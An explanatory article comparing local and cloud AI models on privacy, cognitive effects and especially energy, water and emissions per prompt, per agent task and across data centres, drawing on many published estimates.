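# Is AI use harmful to users? The environmental, privacy and cognitive costs of local and cloud models

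## What are local and cloud models, and who bears each cost?

An AI chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It uses a language model, a very large collection of numbers from which a computer calculates, piece by piece, a likely continuation of what the user has typed. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek are among the best-known chatbots. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The number of people may be lower. In a 2025 study, OpenAI and academic researchers counted logged-out visitors by browser cookie, so one person with a phone and a laptop could appear twice. It is unclear whether the company still counts this way, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

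Critics say that chatbots waste energy and water, give away users' private information, and are bad for the mind. One common reply is to run a model at home instead of using a company's servers. Whether that helps depends on the complaint and on what a computer does when someone sends a prompt.

A cloud model runs on a company's servers, and the user's device sends text to it over the internet. A local model is stored and runs on the user's own device. Cloud models handle most AI traffic today, according to *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025). The study distinguishes local from cloud models partly by their number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model. Its local models use at most 20 billion parameters at a time, and its cloud models have at least 100 billion. Local models tend to be smaller because a home computer has less room. But a small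 model can also run in a data centre, and privacy depends on where the model runs, not on its size.

### Training, inference and tokens

Developers train a model before anyone uses it. They feed it billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its parameters (also known as weights) to reduce its mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference is the computation that runs each time somebody uses the model. Running the model on a laptop instead of in the cloud moves only the inference. The training has already happened in a data centre, and the laptop's owner benefits from it as much as a cloud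 customer does.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that an English token is about three-quarters of a word, so a 300-word reply is roughly 400 tokens. The model produces tokens one at a time, and each takes another round of calculation, so longer replies need more computation.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and because the user may never see them, its reply can be much longer than it looks. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026) gave the same 15 prompts to a range of small models on a home graphics card. An Alibaba Qwen model with about 4 billion parameters wrote roughly 1,970 tokens per prompt with its reasoning mode on, while a smaller Qwen model with no such mode wrote about 515.

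An agent is a model with a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a file system. It runs in a loop, planning a step, taking it, looking at the result and planning the next. This multiplies the computation again, because a single instruction such as "book me a train" can set off many rounds of inference.

### One prompt to a cloud chatbot

In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into the websites of 20 popular chatbots and recorded the network traffic that followed. They chose this prompt because its four ordinary words reveal something about the writer's health and hint at a location.

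The browser on the user's device encrypts the message and sends it through the home network and the internet provider to the chatbot company. Encryption stops anyone along the route from reading the message, but the company's servers decrypt it on arrival because the model has to work on the unencrypted text.

Software on those servers then combines the prompt with the company's standing instructions for the model and the earlier part of the conversation. It may also add "memories", which are facts the user asked the chatbot to keep or inferences the system drew from past chats. A four-word prompt can therefore reach the model with a good deal of the user's history.

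Specialised chips turn all this into tokens and calculate a reply, usually while processing other people's requests at the same time (batching). The reply travels back and appears on the screen.

The company that runs a cloud model usually stores each exchange under the user's account, which is why the user can reopen the conversation later. Companies differ in how long they keep it and whether they train new models on it. Many offer a private or temporary mode that typically turns off both storage and training. Jazlan and colleagues also found that 17 of the 20 sites they tested passed some information to at least one outside company.

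Intermediaries such as OpenRouter offer many companies' models through a single interface and may forward the prompt to whichever company runs the chosen model. The prompt then passes through two businesses, each with its own terms.

### The same prompt on a laptop

Running a model at home requires a program and a model file. The common free programs are llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio. llama.cpp is an inference engine, which loads a model and does the arithmetic. Ollama and LM Studio find, download and start models for the user, and LM Studio can use llama.cpp as its engine.

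In *llama.cpp guide*, the programmer Simon Willison gives two commands that install llama.cpp on a Mac and download gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two models whose weights OpenAI has published. The model is a 12-gigabyte file from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. According to Hugging Face's *llama.cpp*, such a file contains the weights, the table for splitting text into tokens and some descriptive data. Once downloaded, the model no longer needs the internet.

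Next the program copies the weights from the disk into memory that the graphics chip can reach. Graphics chips suit the task because they do huge numbers of small multiplications in parallel. The weights have to fit in this memory, which is a problem for most home computers. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, has 47 billion parameters, which would fill 94 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Quantization stores each number at lower precision. At four bits each, the model shrinks to about 24 gigabytes, which a single workstation graphics card can hold, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues note. The rounding loses some accuracy. The llama.cpp README lists settings from eight bits down to one and a half.

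The user then opens a page in the browser at an address beginning with "localhost". The laptop itself serves this page, which looks like a website. The four words go from the keyboard to the memory, the graphics chip calculates, and the reply appears. On Willison's well-equipped MacBook Pro, with 64 gigabytes of memory, gpt-oss-20b ran at about 82 tokens per second, so a 300-word answer would take around five seconds. On the 16-gigabyte card that Zähl and colleagues used, much smaller models ran at 57 to 329 tokens per second.

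No other company's computer has handled the prompt, and any saved chat is on the user's own disk. But a bare model file contains no live map or list of open pharmacies, so the model can identify what kind of shop sells pregnancy tests but cannot reliably identify one nearby. The user can fix that by connecting a web search tool, but the search company then receives the query.

### Open weights and installed apps

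Two things that sound like "local" are something else, and people who want to keep their text at home can easily trip over either.

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Outsiders can use a closed-weight model only by sending requests to servers run by its developer or by a company the developer has licensed. Only open-weight models can be local, but many people use them in the cloud. DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and Mistral have all released open-weight models, and all four run chatbot websites that were among the 20 in the test by Jazlan and colleagues. A person who types into DeepSeek's website sends text to DeepSeek's servers, just as a ChatGPT user sends text to OpenAI's. Publishing the weights changes where the text goes only if the user, or another company the user trusts more, downloads and runs the model.

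An installed app may not run its model locally either. The desktop apps for ChatGPT and Claude send prompts to a server. Ollama began as a tool for running models locally and now also runs them in the cloud. In *Cloud models* (2025), the company announced that users could run models too large for a personal computer on its own data-centre hardware, with the same commands. In *Ollama Cloud* (2026), the data scientist who blogs as datawookie uses `ollama run gpt-oss:120b-cloud` to run a 120-billion-parameter model that would not fit on a laptop. The `cloud` at the end of the command means that the prompt goes to Ollama's servers.

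The initial cloud list also included `gpt-oss:20b-cloud`, the same model that Willison ran on a laptop. One set of weights can therefore be a local or a cloud model, depending on whether the name ends in `-cloud`.

Ollama says in its *Privacy Policy* (2026) that it has no access to prompts people run locally. It says it processes cloud prompts on servers, keeps them only as long as the request takes and does not train on them. Cloud use requires an account, and people can turn the cloud features off, according to Ollama's *Cloud*.

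To check whether a program can run its model locally, a user can disconnect from the internet and ask it something, since a local model will still answer. LM Studio's *Offline Operation* says its local models work offline, and that a connection is needed mainly to search for models, download them and check for updates. This test doesn't show what the program sends once it is back online.

### Who pays

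The energy use, water use and emissions of AI mostly affect people other than the user. A data centre shares an electricity grid, and often a water supply, with its neighbours, and its carbon emissions contribute to climate change, which affects everyone. Users see none of this on a bill, except as an unknown part of a subscription. People who run a model at home pay for the electricity themselves, and Zähl and colleagues point out that this can add up over months for a daily user. The power station's emissions still affect everyone. When the concern is environmental, most people who ask whether AI use is harmful to users are really asking whether their use harms others.

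Running a model locally instead of in the cloud could raise or lower its environmental impact. A data centre spreads a chip's power over many requests, while a laptop serves one person but usually runs a much smaller model. The impact also depends on the type of model and how it is used. A large reasoning model does far more computation per question than a small non-reasoning one, and someone who leaves an agent running all afternoon uses far more computation than someone who asks three questions a day.

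Users lose privacy, and so does anyone they write about. People paste in emails that contain other people's details, ask about a relative's symptoms, or submit an employer's confidential code to be fixed. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes such disclosures as frequent. The relative hasn't agreed to this and probably never finds out. Chats also lack the legal protection that covers a conversation with a doctor. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, notes that courts in the United States can subpoena them.

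Where a model runs affects privacy, because no company holds a copy of the chats when the model is local. The model itself and the user's habits also matter. Models can memorise pieces of their training data and reproduce them later. Critics accused Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot trained on messages from the KakaoTalk app, of giving out addresses and bank accounts this way. If a company trains on its customers' chats, something a customer types today could in principle surface in a later model, and anyone who downloaded that model would have it too. A user who types no names into a cloud chatbot may give away less than one who keeps years of unencrypted local chats on a shared family laptop.

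Effects on mood, thinking and skill fall first on the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises concerns about dependence on companion apps, which have tens of millions of users, and about the loss of skills when people hand tasks over to AI, according to a summary by the law blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The evidence on psychological effects is still early. One example of skill loss, which also affects patients, is that clinicians detected fewer tumours during colonoscopies after several months of working with AI assistance.

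Where a model runs probably matters little to the person reading its reply, since the same words are equally flattering or misleading from a server or a laptop. The choice of model could matter a good deal more, because models differ in how readily they agree with their users. How people use the model could also matter more. For example, a student who asks for a finished essay gets different practice from one who asks for criticism of a draft. But people who run models at home also choose the model and its instructions, instead of leaving those choices to a company with an interest in keeping them talking.

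## How much energy and water does one use of a cloud model take?

Published estimates of the electricity used for one short chatbot answer range from about 0.03 to 3.3 watt-hours (Wh). A 100-watt television uses 1 Wh every 36 seconds, so it would use the same amount of electricity in about one second to two minutes.

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) includes 33 such estimates in a database of 134 published figures on the energy use of AI tasks. They differ a hundredfold, partly because some researchers counted only the chips that calculate the answer, while others added the rest of the server and the cooling of the building. Some measured a small model, and others guessed at the size of a large one. Some ran one request at a time in a laboratory, while a commercial service runs many at once. Energy use also depends on the length of the answer.

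### Google's 0.24 watt-hours

Bahi found only three AI companies that publish figures for a single query: Google, OpenAI and Mistral. Only Google has explained how it measured the energy. It recorded the power drawn over a day or longer by the machines that run the Gemini chatbot, then divided the energy by the number of prompts. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh.

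The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this while they worked, and the ordinary processors and memory in the same machines used 0.06 Wh. Google also keeps spare machines running in case demand jumps or other machines fail, and these used 0.02 Wh. Cooling and power conversion used the remaining 0.02 Wh.

A figure's measurement boundary is the set of these parts that it includes. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the working chips, as many laboratory studies do, they got 0.10 Wh. This is lower than the 0.14 Wh above because they also included only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, to imitate a well-tuned laboratory test. The estimate for Google's prompts is therefore 0.10 or 0.24 Wh, depending on the method. Similarly, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does the Energy Go?* that readings from their server's graphics chips alone missed 41 to 45% of the electricity it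 used, not counting cooling of the building.

Google's boundary is wide, but it leaves out the internet connection, the user's own device and the training of the model.

Google calculates its published median of 0.24 Wh by ranking its models by average energy per prompt, finding the model that served the middle prompt in that ranking, and taking that model's average. Elsworth and colleagues chose this method because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would pull up an ordinary average. The median therefore describes a typical prompt fairly well, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would underestimate total energy use.

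The Decoder criticised Google for not saying how long a typical prompt is and for leaving out document analysis, image generation, audio and video. The criticism is fair, because someone who uploads a long report to Gemini learns little from the figure.

These figures also go out of date quickly. According to Elsworth and colleagues, the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mainly because Google improved its models. That would put the 2024 figure near 8 Wh.

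### Five drops of water

Google's estimate is 0.26 millilitres (mL) of water per prompt, or about five drops. Elsworth and colleagues calculated this from the energy a prompt uses, leaving out the electricity for cooling and power conversion. They multiplied the rest, about 0.22 Wh, by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, the average amount of fresh water that Google's data centres consume, mostly by evaporating it to cool machines.

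The calculation ignores the water that power stations use to generate the electricity. Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, accused Google of "hiding the critical information", according to Windows Central. An earlier estimate that Ren co-wrote did include this water, and came to between 10 and 50 mL per answer for GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Elsworth and colleagues describe their five drops as orders of magnitude lower than that estimate, but they did not adjust for the power-station water, which explains part of the difference.

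Even the higher figure is small for one person. Twenty chatbot answers at 50 mL each would add one litre to a person's water use, and the average American uses about 1,600 litres a day, according to a figure quoted in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026). In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, Masley objected that coverage of Ren's criticism would reinforce a false belief that chatbots add significantly to people's water use.

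The carbon figure, 0.03 grams of CO2 per prompt, depends on an accounting choice. Market-based accounting lets Google subtract its purchases of clean electricity from its emissions, which gives 94 grams per kilowatt-hour for its electricity in 2024. Location-based accounting uses the actual mix of power stations on the local grids, which gives 345 grams. The electricity for one prompt emits 0.02 grams by the first method and about 0.08 by the second. Making the hardware, along with some smaller sources, adds 0.01 grams either way, so the total is 0.03 grams with market-based accounting and about 0.09 with location-based accounting.

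### Other estimates for a short answer

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh and 0.3 mL of water. He didn't explain the method behind these figures, and people outside OpenAI don't know which machines they cover or how long the average answer was.

Researchers at Microsoft took a different approach and calculated the energy from public data about hardware. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, a paper that the journal *Joule* published in 2026, used in essence this formula:

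energy per answer = building overhead × server power × tokens in the answer ÷ tokens the server writes per second

The estimate is based on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which draws at most 10.2 kilowatts and is assumed to draw about 70% of that when busy. The server's speed when full of requests comes from benchmarks. Energy use was calculated for 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and overhead, for large open-weight models with more than 200 billion parameters each. With a median answer of 300 tokens, the median energy was 0.31 Wh, and half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

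For answers about 15 times longer, such as those of reasoning models, the median energy use rose 13-fold to 3.91 Wh. This estimate may be too low because the benchmarks stopped at 4,000 tokens and the researchers assumed the server keeps the same speed beyond that point, although in practice it slows down.

Oviedo and colleagues also explain that some older figures were so high because they were calculated as if each request had the hardware to itself. One was a much-quoted 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh per ChatGPT query. Some laboratory tests also run one request at a time. One such test of Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model from Meta, gave about 1 Wh per answer. Oviedo and colleagues estimated 0.09 Wh for the same model on a fully loaded server, and two measurements under realistic loads gave 0.04 and 0.05 Wh.

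Their median has the same limitation as Google's. They estimate that a billion ordinary queries a day would need about 0.7 gigawatt-hours, or 0.7 Wh per query, more than twice the median. This average is higher because long answers raise it and because the total accounts for spare machines and uneven demand, which the median leaves out.

Bahi tried to make the published figures comparable, so that each included the whole server and the building but not spare machines or manufacturing. If a figure covered only the chips, Bahi multiplied it by 1.72, because chips accounted for 58% of the energy in Google's measurement. If it covered the server but not the building, Bahi multiplied it by 1.13. Most of the figures needed no change.

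The estimates still differed a hundredfold after this adjustment. The lowest is for a model with 8 billion parameters, and the highest is the 2023 estimate. Bahi also compared only the five estimates for ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini answers, or for a large model on a busy commercial service, and these ranged from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh. So the boundary explains about a factor of two, and the rest comes mostly from model size and how busy the server is.

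For each task, Bahi then took the median of the most relevant estimates:

| Task | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |

The first figure is the best supported because estimates made in different ways agree with it. It also matches Altman's number exactly, but he did not explain how that number was calculated. The reasoning figure is weaker because nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single modelling study, although the Microsoft result of 3.91 Wh is close to it.

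Reasoning uses more energy mainly because the model writes more. Luo and colleagues gave an open-weight Qwen model 90 competition mathematics problems, with its reasoning mode on and then off. With reasoning on, it wrote 75% more tokens and used about 76% more energy per problem, so the energy per token hardly changed.

### Why agents use so much more

The table's figure for an agent is about 440 times its figure for a short answer. Mytton argues in *Energy use of AI inference* that energy per query has become a weak unit because the system may make dozens of requests to handle one from a person.

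A language model keeps no memory between calls. After an agent opens a file or runs a command, the program sends the model the whole conversation again, with the new result at the end. The context (all the text the model has to take into account) therefore grows with each step.

Couch, who works in software, examined Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its context holds about 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions before the user types anything. A short message such as "Familiarize yourself, please!" sets off five or ten large queries, because the agent has to list the files, read the results and decide what to open next.

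Companies avoid repeating all the work by caching. When a model first processes a piece of text, the server can store the intermediate results, then reuse them at the next step and process only the new text. But the model still has to read those results for every token it writes, so re-reading a long conversation takes some energy. How much it takes is the main uncertainty in estimating an agent's footprint.

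Claude Code saves a log of how many tokens each call used, and two people have used their own logs to estimate their electricity.

Couch started from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a ChatGPT query with 100,000 input tokens uses about 40 Wh. Anthropic charges five times as much for output tokens as for uncached input tokens, and a tenth as much for cached input tokens as for uncached ones. Couch assumed that energy use follows the same ratios, which gave 390 Wh per million uncached input tokens, 1,950 Wh per million output tokens and 39 Wh per million cached tokens. The median session had 24 requests and 592,000 tokens, and came to about 41 Wh. A median working day, with two or three agents running at once, came to about 1,300 Wh. Couch calls this "napkin math" and admits that prices reflect business strategy as well as cost.

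In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate researcher Zeke Hausfather reports typing 1,138 prompts into Claude Code over eight weeks in 2026. The prompts set off more than 14,000 model calls and used 3.2 billion tokens, or about 2.9 million per prompt. Hausfather estimates that they took 170 kWh in total (range 70 to 330), or about 150 Wh per prompt. At the rates published for chatbots, the same prompts would have used 0.3 kWh in total.

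The agent figure in the table above comes only from this source, so it describes one heavy user. Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh, roughly 15 times as much as Couch's, because it involved more than a hundred calls and around ten million tokens. A person who asks an agent to rename some files will use far less energy than either.

### What it costs to re-read

About 96% of Hausfather's tokens were cached tokens that the agent re-read, and only 0.4% were text that it wrote. The result therefore depends heavily on how much energy it takes to process a cached token, which no AI company has published.

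Hausfather assumed that a cached token takes 10% of the energy of a fresh one, and tried 1% and 25% as lower and upper limits. At Couch's 390 Wh per million fresh tokens, re-reading the cached tokens alone would take 12 kWh at 1%, 120 kWh at 10% and 300 kWh at 25%. Hausfather also checked the total with three published methods, which gave broadly similar answers. But the central case in each uses a ratio near 10%, taken from the price list, so their agreement is weak evidence for that ratio.

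*Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues, November 2026) measured the energy use of a small server running an open-weight Qwen model. A cached call used 54% of the energy of an uncached one with 4,000 tokens of input, and 10% with about 32,000 tokens. This gives some independent support to the one-tenth assumption for long inputs, although coding agents often work with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

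The same researchers also interrupted agents partway through a task and measured the energy they used to finish it. The contexts were short, at most 7,333 tokens. Keeping the cache reduced the text the model had to process from scratch by 86%, but the energy by only 8%. The model still had to write its replies, and the server still drew power while it waited for tools.

*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) suggests a higher energy use for cached text. The researchers fitted a formula to energy measurements of 13 open-weight models on H100 chips, then applied it to the median request to GitHub Copilot's coding agent, which has 68,000 tokens of input, 63,000 of them cached, and 247 tokens of output. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula gives 1,788 joules without caching and 669 joules with it (one watt-hour is 3,600 joules).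 A request with only the 5,000 fresh tokens would take 138 joules.

The 63,000 earlier tokens add about 1,650 joules if the model processes them afresh and 531 joules if they are cached. A cached token therefore takes about a third as much energy as a fresh one, which is above Hausfather's upper limit. The ratio should be lower for the bigger models that most coding agents use, because in this formula the energy needed to process fresh text rises faster with model size than the energy needed to re-read cached text.

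*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) shows that energy estimates for the same work can vary widely with the method. It analyses ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, which came to nearly a billion tokens, 94.8% of them cached reads. EcoLogits, a widely used estimator that bases the chips' energy only on the tokens a model writes, gave about 10 kWh. The paper's own method, which also counts the energy of re-reading, gave about 250 kWh. Assuming that re-reading cached text takes no energy lowered that figure to 37 kWh, and assuming that it takes as much as reading new text raised it to 456 kWh.

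They also tested three open-weight models and found that each new token took longer to write as the context grew. In the two models that read their context from a cache, cached text slowed the writing as much as fresh text did. This supports the idea that re-reading takes energy, but doesn't show how much. They checked their formula against requests of about 500 tokens, far shorter than those in the logs, and say their figures are towards the high end of the plausible range.

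The engineer made 746 requests that set the agent to work. The average request took 13 Wh by one method and about 330 Wh by the other. Hausfather's figure of 150 Wh falls between the two.

Luo and colleagues measured energy use directly, without relying on a price list, by metering a whole server while an agent worked through 50 software-repair tasks. The average task took about 830 Wh. But the server, which had two graphics chips, ran only one task at a time and drew about 1,400 watts on average. While the agent waited for a test to finish, the graphics chips sat nearly idle, but the rest of the machine kept drawing power. A cloud company would use that time to run other people's work on the chips, so 830 Wh is probably too high for a cloud agent. The result still suggests that estimates in the hundreds of watt-hours are believable for a substantial task.

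### A year of one person's use

By Bahi's figures, someone who gets twenty short answers and three reasoning answers a day from a cloud chatbot uses about 21 Wh, roughly the same as 13 minutes of television. The short answers take 6.8 Wh and the reasoning answers take about 14 Wh, or two-thirds of the total.

If the same person also gives a coding agent one task a day, that adds about 150 Wh.

Emissions depend on the grid that supplies the data centre, which may be in a different country from the user. Vartziotis and colleagues give average figures of 384 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour for the United States and 35 grams for Sweden, which has a much cleaner grid. Multiplying by 365 days gives:

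| Daily use | Wh per day | kWh per year | CO2 per year, US grid | CO2 per year, Swedish grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 short and 3 reasoning answers | 21 | 7.7 | 2.9 kg | 0.3 kg |
| 1 agent task | 150 | 55 | 21 kg | 1.9 kg |
| Both | 171 | 62 | 24 kg | 2.2 kg |

The average American home uses 863 kWh of electricity a month. A year of the chatbot answers uses as much electricity as that home does in about six and a half hours, and a year of the answers and the agent together uses as much as it does in a little over two days. Generating the electricity for a year of the chatbot answers on the US grid emits as much CO2 as driving a typical American car 7 miles. Including the agent raises that to 60 miles.

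Cooling also uses a modest amount of water. At Google's rate, the chatbot answers would use about 25 mL a day, and adding the agent would raise the total to about 200 mL. These figures exclude the water that power stations use.

Bahi's range for the chatbot answers is 6.6 to 122 Wh a day, mostly because estimates for reasoning models vary so much. For the agent task it is 60 to 290 Wh. At the top of both ranges, the total would be about 150 kWh a year, or five to six days of an average American home's electricity. These figures leave out spare machines, which made up about a tenth of Google's total, as well as training and chip manufacturing.

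Someone who works with agents all day uses much more energy. Hausfather's average day took about 3 kWh, more than two refrigerators use in a day. A year at that rate would take about 1,100 kWh, a tenth of the electricity an average American household uses, and emit about 370 kg of CO2. That is about 2% of the average American's total emissions, and slightly more than a year of running an electric clothes dryer emits.

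Heavy users can reduce their energy use without giving up agents. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting a new session for each task, so that the agent doesn't carry earlier work along, would have cut their engineer's energy use by up to about 60%. The saving would be smaller if the agent had to look up information again. They also estimate that doing all the work with Anthropic's largest model would take about ten times as much energy as with its smallest, assuming that both needed the same number of steps. The smallest model could save less energy than this if it failed and had to start again.

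## Do small per-prompt figures settle the environmental question?

The best-known argument for not worrying about one's own chatbot use is Masley's *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*. Masley, a writer and former physics teacher, estimates that an average ChatGPT prompt emits 0.28 grams of CO2. This is about three times Google's location-based figure, partly because it includes the energy used by the internet connection and a share of training the model. The average American emits about 150,000 times as much in a day.

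On these numbers, it takes around 1,000 prompts to raise an American's daily emissions by 1%. Masley, in *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad*, adds that reading 1,000 replies of 100 words each would take six and a half hours, time the reader would not spend driving or shopping. *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?*, a July interview (Bateman and Masley, 2026), estimates 200 to 1,000 prompts, for water as well as emissions.

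In *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?* (2025), Hannah Ritchie, head of research at Our World in Data, checked Masley's assumptions and agreed with Masley's conclusion. She returned to the subject in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). The average person in the European Union accounts for about 17,000 Wh of electricity a day, counting industry and offices as well as homes. That would cover 6,800 questions with several thousand words of input each.

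Ketan Joshi, who writes about energy and climate, argues in *Big tech’s selective disclosure masks AI’s real climate impact* that this is the wrong calculation. Joshi shares The Decoder's objection that Google's median leaves out images and video, and adds that companies put AI into search results and toolbars, so many queries are ones users never asked for. Meanwhile, the growth rate of Google's total energy use doubled between 2023 and 2024. Hausfather, whose agent logs appeared in the last section, raises a similar doubt in Skeptical Science, noting that the reassuring figures seem hard to reconcile with the size of the industry.

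### How the small numbers add up

Data centres run email, video streaming and online banking as well as AI. They used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, a trillion watt-hours each) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The IEA expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity. Our World in Data calculates from IEA data that the centres that mainly run AI used 155 TWh in 2025, about 0.5% of the world's electricity. That was 50% more than in 2024, even though the energy needed for a given AI task had been falling at least tenfold a year.

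The research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that all data centres will use 565 TWh in 2026, up from 447 TWh in 2025, and more than 1,200 TWh by 2030. It expects servers built for AI to use 175 TWh in 2026, excluding cooling. Adding a proportional share of cooling and other overheads would bring this to about 267 TWh. The same calculation for 2025 gives 147 TWh, close to the IEA's figure.

Bahi connects one person's use to these totals with a simple calculation. If a billion people each use E watt-hours (Wh) a day, together they use E gigawatt-hours a day, an average of E/24 gigawatts (GW). At 24 Wh each, that is 1 GW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

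| What each of a billion people does in a day | Wh per person | Average power (GW) | Share of all data-centre electricity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 short answer | 0.34 | 0.014 | 0.02% |
| 20 short and 3 reasoning answers | 21 | 0.88 | 1.4% |
| The same, plus 1 long document, 2 images and 1 agent task | 176 | 7.3 | 11% |
| 20 short answers and 10 agent tasks | 1,510 | 63 | 97% |

A billion short answers a day therefore draw about 14 megawatts, which is trivial for the grid. The IEA similarly estimates that simple AI queries would use less than 4 TWh a year if they replaced every conventional web search. But if each of a billion people gave an agent ten tasks a day, the agents would need almost as much electricity as all the world's data centres now use.

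Bahi offers these as illustrations of scale, not forecasts. The agent figure comes from one heavy user's logs, and the plausible range for the last row is 25 to 122 GW. Few people use AI that way yet. More than 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots, according to the Epoch AI guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). But Hausfather told Fast Company Middle East that agents are increasingly dominant, whereas a year earlier most use was simple chat.

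Masley answers the claim that small uses "add up" by arguing that if chatting makes up a tiny fraction of each person's emissions, it makes up a similarly tiny fraction of everyone's. This is correct for chat, but it doesn't explain the industry's total. Working Bahi's formula backwards, the 155 TWh that AI-focused centres used in 2025 is an average of 17.7 GW. Shared among a billion people, that is about 425 Wh each per day, twenty times what the moderate chatbot user in the table needs.

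The rest goes to developing models, running agents, generating video, and uses that people don't think of as AI, such as choosing advertisements or detecting fraud. Masley agrees that personal chatbot use is a tiny part of AI's footprint.

The 425 Wh figure is also a rough upper limit on an ordinary user's responsibility. A full share of the whole industry's electricity use, including the parts the user never uses, would add 2.5% to the average European's daily electricity use, or a little over 1% to an American's. That is noticeable but modest, though the IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030.

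### Training, spare machines and chips

Per-prompt figures usually include only the electricity used to answer the prompt. Of the 132 energy estimates Bahi compared, only one fully includes the energy used by the spare machines companies keep running, and none of the per-task figures includes the energy needed to make the hardware.

Training is the most familiar omission from per-prompt figures. Our World in Data reports Epoch AI's estimate that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025, took about 0.31 TWh. That is 0.2% of the electricity AI-focused data centres used that year. But the estimate covers only the final training run. Companies use far more computation for experiments, abandoned approaches and models they never release. Ostrovsky cites estimates for OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, in which the final run took less than a quarter of the computation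 used for research and development.

A prompt uses little electricity even when its share of the energy used in development is included. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh on this basis, roughly double the usual estimates for answering alone. An American household would have to send more than 400 such messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use.

MiniMax and Z.ai publish the weights of their models, so the environmental impact of developing them matters to anyone thinking of switching to a local model. Running such a model at home neither undoes nor adds to that impact, although many downloads may give a developer more reason to train a successor.

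Making chips also takes a lot of energy, much of it from fossil fuels. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes the most advanced chips, uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, and the island's grid runs mostly on coal and gas, according to *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion* (Kolasi and Damiani, 2026). The paper attributes 76 million tonnes of CO2 to making chips for AI in 2026, about half as much as it attributes to AI's electricity use.

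In Google's per-prompt figures, hardware adds only about an eighth to the location-based emissions from electricity. The difference from the annual total is probably due in part to timing. A per-prompt figure spreads the emissions from making a chip over its working life, while an annual total counts all the chips made that year, and in a boom many of those will serve future prompts. Kolasi and Damiani's share, 40% of the whole chip industry, is also a guess.

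### People who live near data centres

A global average is a poor guide to how a data centre affects the town next to it. Data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's, according to Our World in Data. Masley compares them to stadiums, which strain a local grid more than a coffee shop does because they serve so many people at once. The comparison is fair, but the strain falls on people nearby, while most of a chatbot's users live elsewhere.

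The effect of data centres on electricity bills is unclear. New demand can raise prices if a utility has to build power stations and lines and passes on the cost. It can also lower them if the grid has spare capacity, because more customers then share the fixed costs. Ostrovsky reports that prices in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centres, often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

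This may be changing. Wholesale electricity prices in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year before, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some analysts instead blame the grid operator's poor forecasts. They note that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices.

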